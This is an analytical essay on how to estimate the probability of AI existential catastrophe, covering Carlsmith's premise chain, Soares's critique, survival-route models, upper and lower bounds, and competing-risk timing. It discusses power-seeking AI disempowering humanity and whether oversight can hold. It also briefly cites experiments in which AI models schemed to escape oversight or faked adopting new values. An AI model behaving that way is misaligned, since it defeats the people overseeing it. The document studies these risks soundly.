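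Carlsmith tried to check his own chain by shortening it to three premises: that APS systems become feasible (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build (35%) and that misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering people (20%). This gives 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. The shorter chain should be at least as likely as the longer one, because every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies these three. The difference is small enough to be rounding, and it goes in the opposite direction from the multiple-stage fallacy. The check is weak, however, because Carlsmith already knew the longer chain's answer and says he had become used to thinking in six premises.

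*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports later estimates of the same six premises from a larger group of superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term predictions. Their median probabilities were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. When asked for the probability that all six premises were true, they gave a median of 1%, about five times as high.

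The multiple-stage fallacy would produce this, but so can multiplying the median estimates for each step. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One gives 20% and 90%, another gives 90% and 20%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median result is 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

The chain helped to locate the disagreement, which a direct guess of 1% or 5% would not have done. Multiplying the first four medians gives a 10% chance that misaligned AI does at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070, against Carlsmith's 13.5%. Nearly all the difference between the forecasters' 0.2% and Carlsmith's 5% comes from their estimates of what happens after that damage. Carlsmith gave a 38% chance that it leads to permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe, while the forecasters' medians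 imply 2%. Part of that difference concerns values, because the forecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment by AI would count as an existential catastrophe.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low, partly because of the argument's form. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will give each a probability near 50%, which makes the combined probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

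Soares tested this on himself. For the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He was certain that incentives to build APS systems would be strong, so the premise about the difficulty of alignment should have had the same probability in both versions, but he lowered it from 95% to 90%. These were one person's quick guesses, but they suggest that extra steps can lower an estimate without any new information.

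Adding the condition has a small effect compared with Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith. Carlsmith's probabilities give 4.6% and Soares's give 77%, about 17 times as high. Both use the same three premises, so the whole gap comes from the probabilities they assign. Soares's probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the feasibility of APS systems, 2.7 times for the difficulty of alignment and almost 5 times for catastrophe if misaligned systems are possible.

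Soares could reply that the argument's structure influenced the probabilities people assigned, because listing everything that must go wrong encourages them to assume that things go right by default. He considers catastrophe the default and survival a narrow target. In his reversed version of the argument, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to express uncertainty might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares doesn't endorse those numbers, but uses them to show that moderate probabilities produce a low risk estimate when the chain leads to catastrophe and a high one when it leads to survival.

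Carlsmith had already written positive versions of his own argument, listing six ways for things to go well. Any one of the six would be enough to avoid his scenario, so these versions are an "or" model of survival and restate the original chain. With 50% for each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 63/64, or 98.4%. Soares instead wants people to compare a chain that ends in catastrophe with one that ends in survival.

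Carlsmith found this helpful, but objected that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. It could, for instance, have less than 20 years and still succeed. If humanity always survives when all three hold and has a 30% chance of surviving when they don't, its overall chance of survival is

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 0.4575,

and the risk falls from 77.5% to about 54%. To justify the higher figure, a pessimist has to show that missing any one of the three conditions is almost always fatal, even if the other two hold.

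The same test applies to Carlsmith's chain, since a catastrophe might occur even if one of his premises is false. The main cases he considers are futures where incentives to build APS systems are weak, and futures where alignment is easy but people still get it wrong. He doubted that these account for close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they accounted for half, adding them would only double his estimate, to about 10%.

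Carlsmith was more willing to change a parameter. Soares had argued that few AI systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage but unable to kill everyone, and Carlsmith replied that he was considering a stronger link between the two. Raising the probability of disempowerment after such damage from 40% to 80% would bring his total to about 10%. He also accepted that a common cause, such as very fast AI progress or general incompetence, could link several premises. But he saw little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds.

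An analyst should multiply probabilities when several things must all happen, so the general complaint that chains of conditions give low answers does not refute Carlsmith's. Critics who think Carlsmith has omitted important routes to catastrophe can publish a rival model that gives each of those routes a probability, so that others can check whether the routes are distinct and how much they add to the risk. Soares's numbers for Carlsmith's premises allow that kind of comparison, but his chain of conditions for survival uses borrowed probabilities and is not yet a rival estimate.

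### Repeated exposure to the same risk

A chain may describe only one AI system, and people will probably build many. One LessWrong contributor estimated the risk from the first AGI project at 5.25% by multiplying the probabilities of four conditions: the AI has goals that could give it a reason to take over (35%), its developers fail to align it (25%), it gains access to resources in the outside world (75%), and it is powerful enough to cause catastrophe (80%). But humanity also has to avoid disaster with every later system, and the same contributor put the overall risk at about 25%.

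If each of *n* systems has the same probability *p* of causing catastrophe, and the outcomes are independent, then

P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5.25%, the risk is 24% for five systems, 42% for ten and 93% for fifty. An overall risk of 25% corresponds to between five and six systems.

However, the contributor did not use this formula and expected far more than six systems. The 25% was a judgement that allowed for two things the formula leaves out. Later systems should be safer, because developers will have had more practice and will have aligned AI to help them. The systems' outcomes will also be closely related.

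The total risk depends heavily on whether the risk falls with each new system and whether the systems' outcomes are related. The total levels off at about 23% if the risk falls by a fifth with each new system, and at about 10% if it halves each time. As an example of related outcomes, suppose there is a 10.5% chance that current alignment methods have a hidden flaw that gives every system a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that there is no danger without the flaw. The first system still carries a risk of 5.25%, but ten systems together carry a risk of only about 10.5%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the flaw exists. Surviving the first few systems would then be good evidence that it doesn't.

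Applying the formula to Carlsmith's 5% would be a mistake. His premises are about whether *some* deployed systems seek power and whether their combined effect disempowers humanity, so they already cover all the systems people deploy before 2070.

### Varying the numbers in the chain

Two reworkings of Carlsmith's chain replaced its single probabilities with ranges. One is an interactive model built in Analytica, a program for modelling uncertainty. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate of existential catastrophe is 9.15%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. The six premises are the same, so the increase comes entirely from the probabilities assigned to them.

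The model can also account for users' uncertainty about their probabilities. Widening the range around each of Carlsmith's numbers lowers the median result from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to deserve a probability of 20% or 80%, for an average of 50%. The four possible products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Their median is 16%, but their mean is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%. The mean is the right figure for someone who wants a single probability of catastrophe, so the lower median does not mean that catastrophe is less likely. If the chain instead listed the steps required for survival, the same uncertainty would lower the median chance of survival and make the risk look higher.

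The Analytica model does change the structure in one way. Users can combine the chain with broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe or the worry that humans would be creating a more capable species, and choose how much weight to give each. If the estimate is 5% from the chain and 1% from the broader arguments, and the chain has three times the weight, the combined estimate is 4%. With equal weights it is 3%. Participants at a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which gave the broader arguments more influence than the default setting did.

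The other reworking, "Dissolving AI Risk", used a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. It drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. Without allowance for the spread of opinion, the survey implied a risk of 18.7%. The simulation's headline result was 1.6%. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave 50% or more.

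Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low estimates much more influence than an ordinary mean. Suppose a person thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. Their overall probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only 1.6%. The author argues that the spread matters more than any average, since a world with almost no risk and a world with very high risk call for different policies. That is a good reason to find out which kind of world this is, but until someone does, the person's overall probability is still about 10%.

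The method also draws each step's probability independently, so a simulated chain can combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of whether people could contain a misaligned AI, even if hardly anyone holds both. If people who give high probabilities for one step tend to do so for the others, keeping each person's answers together would raise the ordinary mean. The author acknowledged that the method handles such correlations poorly.

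The survey also changed some of the structure by assuming that AGI is invented, removing the 2070 deadline and separating AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause extinction. Assuming that APS systems are feasible would by itself raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%, because it removes a premise he had given a 65% probability. The fall to 1.6% came after these changes, with the structure held fixed. When the author merged some steps, leaving four, extremely low results became rarer, but the 1.6% estimate barely changed.

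## Counting the ways humanity survives

Carlsmith asked what would have to happen before a catastrophe, whereas *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive the development of AI. In the paper's model, a catastrophe happens only if all four fail.

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
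- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

"Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. The endpoint includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes futures where AI governs but people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives. The results cover a few thousand years, so they are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's estimates for 2070.

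The analyst multiplies the chances of failure, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier routes have already failed:

In this model, humanity avoids catastrophe if AI reaches a technical plateau, is banned, is aligned, or is kept under effective oversight. Catastrophe occurs only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of each one's probability of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed: P(catastrophe) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no technical plateau, no ban) × P(oversight fails | no technical plateau, no ban, alignment fails).

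The paper explains this assumption with a castaway hoping for a boat from either of two companies. The castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not. If each has a 50% chance of sending one and they decide separately, the chance of being stranded is 25%. If both stay in port during the same storms, that chance is 50%.

The authors work out the result for five imaginary people.

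| Viewpoint | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each route nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and ends up with a probability of catastrophe 6,561 times lower. The authors also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each route somewhere between 5% and 25%. That implies a risk of between 32% and 81%. (The paper puts the lower end at roughly 24%, which would be right for five routes.)

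They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that strong optimism is unreasonable. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of stopping AI must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of succeeding if the plateaus fail. Otherwise the risk exceeds 5%, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

Soares's complaint about chains of conditions also applies to the 6.25% risk estimate, since adding a fifth route with a 50% chance of success would halve it. But in this model, unlike in his reversed argument, humanity survives if any one route succeeds, so moderate probabilities of success for each route still give a low risk.

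### Why each route might fail

The paper argues that every route to survival faces serious difficulties. A technical plateau would have to last for millennia, even though AI systems may come to speed up AI research. Even without surpassing people, AI could be dangerous through sheer numbers if millions of systems with human-level abilities controlled weapons and much of the economy.

A ban would have to last a thousand years, and each government or company would gain by breaking it. The paper suggests an AI accident could lead to a ban, citing the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships. But no accident it mentions has held back a technology for that long.

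Alignment in this sense requires only that an AI not want to destroy humanity. An AI that took no interest in people would qualify, but companies would have no use for it and would build something else. Powerful AI systems might also compete with people for resources or resist human control.

Oversight would have to be close to perfect, because small risks accumulate. A 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 years. Keeping the risk below 5% over 3,000 years would require a yearly chance of at most about 1 in 58,000. Much of this pessimism comes from the long horizon, and someone asking only about this century could reasonably give oversight or a ban a much better chance of success.

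### A fifth route

The calculation assumes that the four routes cover every way of surviving. The authors mention that an analyst could add "other survival stories", but leave this as an exercise for the reader. A fifth route makes a difference only in futures where the other four have failed, so

new total = old total × (1 − s),

where s is the chance that the fifth route saves humanity in those futures. If s is 20%, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to 5% and the pessimist's from 65.6% to 52.5%. The alignment fan's falls from 21.6% to 17.3%, and the cultural plateau fan's from 47.9% to 38.3%. Each estimate falls by a fifth, which is about 13 percentage points for the pessimist and just over 1 for the moderate optimist. To bring the pessimist's risk down to 5%, the new route would need a 92% chance of success.

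The value of s can differ greatly from the route's overall chance of success. For example, a route that works in 20% of all futures, but only in those where alignment also works, has an s of zero and leaves the total unchanged.

### Limits from both ends

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, describes a possible fifth route in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025). In his scenario, there is no plateau, and many superhuman AI systems exist and keep getting more powerful. Alignment has failed, because many or all of them have goals that conflict with humanity's. There is also no oversight in the ordinary sense, because people cannot control some of them at all. Humanity might still survive because any system that tried to take over would face others of similar power. Dung compares this "multipolar" situation to the one among people today, in which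 no individual can wipe out humanity and large groups who wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

He argues from this example that whenever an analyst's list omits a way of surviving, the calculation counts some futures in which humanity survives as catastrophes. The result is therefore too high, and the analyst should treat it as an upper limit.

Lists of disasters have the opposite weakness. An argument about misaligned AI leaves out deliberate misuse, and an argument about misuse leaves out misalignment. An analyst can combine several such arguments, taking care not to count the same futures twice, but may still have missed a route to disaster. The total is then too low, which makes it a lower limit. Dung recommends using both methods:

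P(at least one listed disaster) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ P(every listed survival route fails).

Carlsmith and Cappelen both multiply a chain of probabilities, but Carlsmith's result is a lower limit on the risk, because a catastrophe could happen even if Carlsmith's six premises don't all hold. Cappelen's result is an upper limit, because a catastrophe may not follow even if all four of Cappelen's routes to survival fail.

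The obvious way to fix an incomplete list is to add a leftover category, such as "humanity survives in some other way". Another is to define one of the existing routes more broadly. Cappelen and colleagues did this in their original paper by treating a stable conflict among misaligned AI systems as a limiting case of oversight.

Dung replies that broadening the definition of oversight or adding a leftover category can make the list of ways humanity survives logically complete without improving the estimate. An analyst who gave oversight a 50% probability while thinking only about monitoring tools and off switches has not allowed for rival AI systems, even if the definition of oversight includes them. A leftover category needs its own probability, which the analyst can't choose well without some idea of what the category contains.

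Dung's proposal is useful in practice because it lets one person check two sets of estimates against each other. The analyst who combined takeover, misuse, war and gradual loss of control got 11.5% by treating them as independent. If this analyst also gives each of the four survival routes a 50% chance, for the same endpoint and horizon, the lower limit of 11.5% is above the upper limit of 6.25%, which is impossible. The analyst might decide that the pathways to disaster overlap more than independence implies, or that some of the survival routes deserve less than 50%. With 40% for each route, the upper limit rises to 13% and the two sets of estimates no longer conflict. The resulting range of 11.5% to 13% is narrow, but both ends could still be wrong.

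### How much the list might miss

In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their model in principle gives an upper limit on the risk, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. The host lists the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimates the chance of each. The friend might stay away for some other reason, so this method gives an upper limit on the chance of attendance. But they say that the host understands fairly well why people miss parties, and that it would be "fairly bizarre" if an absent friend's reason was not on the list.

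The host has seen many people miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. Also, even if survival for an unlisted reason is rare, as the authors expect, leaving out those reasons can make the risk estimate much too high. Under the moderate optimist's numbers, humanity survives by a listed route in 93.75% of futures. If some unlisted route always saved it in the remaining 6.25%, the true risk would be zero rather than 6.25%.

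A prediction market gives a sense of how rare such a reason might be. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, traders in the market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* bet on what the reason would be. At one point, they gave a stable balance among many competing AGIs a probability of 1.3%. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth route with a 20% chance of success, that route accounts for 1.25 percentage points of the resulting 95% chance of survival, or about 1.3% of it. A route can therefore be an unusual reason for survival and still remove a fifth of the risk. The match with the market's figure is a coincidence, and the market's "okay" outcome is much more demanding than survival. For the pessimist, the same route would account for about 28% of the futures in which humanity survives, so an unlisted reason would not be bizarre.

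Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add multipolar outcomes as a fifth route. They connect this route with "scalable oversight", research on using weaker AI systems that people trust to supervise stronger ones. This changes Dung's example, in which all the systems could be misaligned, because the systems that protect humanity are aligned with it.

They also argue that many AI systems may be safer than one. Suppose that superintelligent AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. With a single system, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. With many, about 30% will be aligned, and if the systems bargain with one another, humanity survives with about 30% of the resources. The authors point out that the systems might fight instead, that the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and that aligned systems might be less capable. The argument also depends on some systems being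 aligned even if others are not. If developers all use the same flawed method, every system could be misaligned, and having more of them would help only if they kept one another in check as Dung describes.

### When the listed probabilities are wrong

An estimate of extinction risk that omits a survival route is sure to be too high only if its other numbers are right. Suppose the moderate optimist gives alignment a 50% chance of success when the evidence supports only 20%, and overlooks a fifth route with a 20% chance. The correct risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8%, which is higher than the 6.25% that was meant to be the upper limit. A lower limit calculated from a list of disasters can likewise be wrong if the analyst has overestimated their probabilities.

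Rory Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues have not given strong reasons to doubt that AI will be aligned. He points out that countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but their conflicts need not end in anyone's destruction. An AI might likewise want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity.

The authors reply that countries deter one another because they are roughly equal in strength, which may not be true of people and superintelligent AI. They also cite newer experiments in which AI models schemed to escape oversight or pretended to have adopted new values. These results are evidence that training can fail to produce the intended goals, but they do not show how often such a failure would lead to humanity's destruction.

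Raising the moderate optimist's figure for alignment from 50% to 90% would lower the total risk from 6.25% to 1.25%, and cutting that figure to 10% would raise the total to 11.25%. Either change would affect the total more than adding a fifth route with a 20% chance of success.

### Plateaus that leave some risk

The upper limit also holds only if each listed route guarantees survival. Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, doubts that a plateau in AI progress would do so. Drawing on Kasirzadeh, she argues that AI could stop improving and still expose humanity to accumulative risk, which builds up as AI spreads through society and weakens institutions.

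Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Banks gradually keep less cash in reserve, without any of them intending to cause a crisis. For a long time nothing goes wrong, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Eventually reserves are so low that a shock brings down the system. She thinks this also makes a timely ban less likely, since a society becoming fragile may have no serious accident to alert it until it is too late.

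Suppose that a plateau of either kind leaves a 4% chance of catastrophe through this slow weakening. The moderate optimist gives the two plateaus together a 75% chance of success, so the total risk rises by 0.75 × 0.04, or 3 percentage points, to 9.25%. The pessimist's total rises by less than 1 point, because the pessimist expects both plateaus to fail. The strong optimist, who gives the plateaus a 99% chance of success, has the largest proportional increase, from 0.01% to about 4%, which is roughly 400 times as high.

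Cappelen and colleagues answer that their definitions already cover this case. If fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over several hundred years, they would have been powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, so there would have been no technical plateau. This answer preserves the formula, but Dung's point about leftover categories still applies, because the definition helps only if analysts follow it when they estimate probabilities. Someone who gave a technical plateau a 50% probability while imagining that AI stays roughly as it is now would have to lower that figure.

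The later figures, for alignment and oversight, would need to change too. If the moderate optimist moves the 3% of dangerous futures out of the plateaus but leaves alignment and oversight at 50% each, the total comes to 7% instead of 9.25%. That calculation assumes that alignment or oversight would prevent three-quarters of these catastrophes, but a society can become fragile even when every AI system does what its operator wants.

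The authors also acknowledge that the US and China might fight a nuclear war over AI without either country building extremely powerful AI. They say their aim was to examine how humanity might survive AI, not to list every way it might fail to. Their total is therefore an upper limit on the risk of destruction by extremely powerful AI, and an estimate covering all pathways could be higher.

Vredenburgh also objects to the endpoint. AI systems might leave people alive but take so many resources that their wellbeing is very low, which she thinks could be as bad as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues agree that their definition omits this outcome, but suspect it would add little. They think low wellbeing would most plausibly occur in a world that AI controls, and that competition fierce enough to reduce people to subsistence would probably go on to kill them. They add that an AI in control would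 seemingly have to intend such an outcome. The absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not require that intention.

### Indifference between the layers

A person with no information about the four routes to survival might give each a 50% chance, which would put the chance that all four fail at 6.25%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that this figure is too low even for someone so uncertain, because the routes depend on one another. For example, the best way to supervise powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if the supervising AI is aligned.

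Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that do not, and splits the original 50% equally between them. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so the chance that oversight succeeds falls to 25%. The total becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%, which is 1.5 times the earlier figure. He then adds a third kind of oversight, banning powerful AI, which is also unavailable by this stage. The chance of success falls to about 17%, and the total rises to 10.4%.

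The increase depends on what the original 50% meant. Cappelen's formula uses the chance that oversight succeeds *after* alignment has failed, and someone who already puts that chance at 50% has no reason to reduce it. Grossi treats the 50% as the chance that oversight succeeds before anyone knows whether alignment has failed. His result also depends on how oversight is divided into kinds. If there were ten equally likely kinds and only one were still available, the total risk would be 11.9%. He acknowledges that assigning equal probabilities to unknown possibilities is controversial.

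His observation about dependence is still useful, and it creates a difficulty for the reply to Dung. In that reply, oversight is meant to include using aligned AI to supervise stronger systems, but in the model oversight matters only after alignment has failed. This makes sense if "failed" means that only some powerful systems are misaligned, but if all of them are, no aligned AI is left to supervise them.

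### Unknown routes and failed attempts

Grossi thinks nobody can sensibly estimate the leftover category. If the moderate optimist gives it a 50% chance of success, the total falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. But if the category contained four separate routes, each with a 50% chance, the total would be 0.4%. The leftover category is also hard to estimate in the Manifold market. Although the market lists more than a dozen reasons for a good outcome, traders have put the chance of an unlisted one at 8% at one time and 16% at another.

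Grossi concludes from this that an analyst probably cannot give a number or a range for the overall risk. That goes too far if the listed probabilities are sound, because extra survival routes can only lower the overall risk, so it must lie between 0% and 6.25%. But he also argues that unknown routes might interact with the known ones. Learning about a new route could then change the analyst's estimates for the original four, which would move the upper limit.

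Another problem is that trying one route can affect the others. Grossi imagines that an AI accident leads governments to attempt a ban, and research funding dries up. Extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, more slowly and mostly through AI improving itself. People understand it less well than they would have without the ban, so oversight is less likely to work. He suggests that, similarly, the reaction to nuclear accidents slowed the development of safer reactors and left the world relying on older ones.

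Cappelen's formula can include this effect because it uses the chance that oversight succeeds after a ban has failed. Suppose oversight has a 50% chance of succeeding if nobody has attempted a ban and 30% if an attempt has failed. If the two cases are equally likely once both plateaus have failed, oversight's overall chance of success is 40%, and the moderate optimist's total risk rises from 6.25% to 7.5%.

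The average doesn't help a government decide whether to attempt a ban. If there is no technical plateau and alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk without an attempt is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. After a failed attempt, it is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. On these numbers, attempting a ban reduces the risk only if the ban has more than about a 29% chance of succeeding.

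## Adding competing events and timing

The survival routes in Cappelen's model have no dates. A solution to alignment counts as a success whether it arrives in 2030 or in 2300, but it helps only if it arrives before the AI that would otherwise cause the catastrophe. Another disaster could also cause extinction first. If an asteroid wiped out humanity in 2050, AI could not do so in 2060. An analyst who learned that such an asteroid was likely would have to lower the estimate of extinction risk from AI, even though nothing about AI had changed.

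Medical statisticians routinely deal with this problem. In *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, Stegherr, Beyersmann and colleagues (2019) define a competing event as one that rules out the event under study. In a drug trial where headaches are the event under study, for instance, death is a competing event because a patient who dies before having a headache will never have one.

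### The constant-rate formula

The simplest way to include timing is to give each event a constant rate, which is roughly its chance of happening in any one year if none of the events has happened yet. If *a* is the rate for an AI catastrophe, *b* is the combined rate of all the competing events and *T* is the horizon in years, then

P(an AI catastrophe comes first, within T years) = a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)T)).

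The bracketed term on the right is the probability that at least one of the events happens within the horizon. The formula multiplies this by AI's share of the total rate, which is the chance that the AI catastrophe happens first. Stegherr and colleagues use the same formula for side effects in drug trials.

Suppose that the rate for an AI catastrophe is 0.2% a year and the horizon is 75 years. With no competing events, the formula gives 1 − e^(−0.15), or 13.9%. Other catastrophes at 0.1% a year raise the total rate to 0.3%. The chance of some catastrophe is now 20.1%, and AI's share of that is two-thirds, so the AI figure falls to 13.4%. Now add a lasting solution to alignment, which arrives at a rate of 2% a year and ends the danger from AI. The AI figure becomes

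(0.2 / 2.3) × (1 − e^(−1.725)) = 0.087 × 0.822 ≈ 0.071, or 7.1%.

| Competing events in the model | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Other catastrophes | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Alignment | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Both | 7.1% | 14.0% |

The last column includes other catastrophes that happen after alignment, since aligned AI might not stop an asteroid, for example. Alignment and other catastrophes both lower the AI figure, but only alignment makes humanity safer. Adding other catastrophes to the model lowers the AI figure by half a percentage point and raises the total by more than six.

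The example also assumes that alignment removes every danger from AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that alignment would remove only one of five catastrophic risks. The other four do not depend on misalignment, though aligned AI might help with them. If half of the 0.2% comes from misuse and war, and that half continues after alignment, the AI figure with both competing events is about 10.4% instead of 7.1%.

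### Leaving the competitors out

*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes estimates like the 13.9% as probabilities in an ideal world where the other events do not exist. The figure is correct for that world and useful to someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is in itself, but it is too high as a forecast.

In medicine the difference can be large. In *Lessons learned*, Lucke, Hazard and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the records of COVID-19 patients in Israeli hospitals in the spring of 2020. In one comparison, they estimated the chance of dying in hospital within 30 days at 37% when they ignored that many patients went home, and 24% when they treated going home as a competing event. Ignoring that patients went home means assuming that they are as likely to die in hospital as patients who are still there.

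Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, summarise a comparison of methods on 186 types of side effect from 17 trials. Turning a constant rate into a probability while ignoring competing events gave estimates that were, on average, twice as high as those from the best available method. Another common method that ignores competing events gave estimates 1.2 times as high on average, but five times as high in the worst case. When competing events were included, assuming constant rates added hardly any error.

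Probabilities that ignore competing events also add up to more than the chance that any of the events happens. In *Competing risks determining event-free survival in early breast cancer*, 37.4% of patients had a relapse, a new tumour or another fatal illness within ten years. The probabilities that each of five kinds of event would come first add up to that total. When the researchers estimated each kind separately, removing patients from the count once they had an event of another kind, the five probabilities added up to 44.5%. In the AI example, the two catastrophes have probabilities of 13.9% and 7.2% when considered separately, which add up to about 21%, but the chance of at least one is 20.1%.

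Converting one kind of figure into the other requires an assumption that nobody can check. The formula assumes that the AI rate stays at 0.2% whether or not the competing events exist. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* notes that data on competing events cannot show whether they are independent, because once a patient dies of a relapse, nobody can observe when the treatment would have been fatal. In the case of AI, the events could easily share a cause. For example, competent governments might bring alignment sooner and also make both kinds of catastrophe rarer.

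### When the danger comes

Constant rates may suit drug trials better than AI, because the danger from AI probably depends on how capable it is. Two analysts could agree that AI on its own carries a 13.9% risk over 75 years but disagree about when the danger will come. If one expects all of it in the first 25 years, at 0.6% a year, the competing events have little time to come first, and including both of them lowers the AI risk to 10.9%. If the other expects all of it in the last 25 years, the risk falls to 3.8%, because by then there is a 65% chance that AI has already been aligned or another catastrophe has happened.

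Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a much shorter period, the 18 months in which AI might go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every cognitive task. The model starts from a 75% chance of losing control of AI during that time, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan divides the danger into "state hazard", which builds up for every month that a dangerous model is in use, and "step hazard", which comes with each advance to a stronger model. Slower development adds months of state hazard without changing step hazard, so delay alone increases the risk, though it helps if people use the time for safety research.

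In one version, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. By then its computing power has grown, so the original path takes a smaller share and the rest goes to more safety research. The pathway to catastrophe is the same in both cases, but the company does much more safety research, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The research also delays development, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. But Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and the 8% figure depends on that reduction being large.

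### Bates's race

Alex Bates, who has taught modelling in health economics, added timing to Carlsmith's chain in "The Race to the End of Humanity", a companion essay to "Dissolving AI Risk". He compared the chain to a hurdles race with a single runner, where the only question is whether the runner finishes. Bates thought it was more important to ask whether AI catastrophe would finish first, ahead of competing events.

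Bates took his numbers from a survey of the AI risk community that he ran in 2022. The answers implied a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if AI is invented, including 9.7% from "out-of-control" AI, meaning AI that does something people did not want. The rest came from people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that used only these medians, alignment would always arrive a few years too late. Such a model would leave out the views of about a fifth of the respondents, who expected alignment before catastrophe.

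In Bates's model, three outcomes race one another:

- **Out-of-control AI catastrophe**, which has to pass through the steps in Carlsmith's chain.
- **Unrelated catastrophe**, which covers a permanent totalitarian regime (possible from now on), an extinction event such as an asteroid or a pandemic (possible from the invention of AI on), and the deliberate use of AI to cause a catastrophe.
- **A good AI outcome**, in which someone solves alignment so completely that the risk of out-of-control AI drops to zero.

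Bates fixed the probability of each step at its survey mean, so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure. He varied only the time each step takes, drawing it at random from the respondents' answers. He assumed that AI would be invented before 2070 and ran the simulation thousands of times.

Without timing, the modelled risk of out-of-control AI catastrophe was 9.8%. With timing, it was 6.7%, just under a third lower. (Bates at one point calls this an increase of about 30%, but his figures show a fall.) He also moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070, the two extreme dates he tried, which roughly halved the risk because people had longer to solve alignment. On average, each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though Bates doubted that his model was good enough to support such a precise claim.

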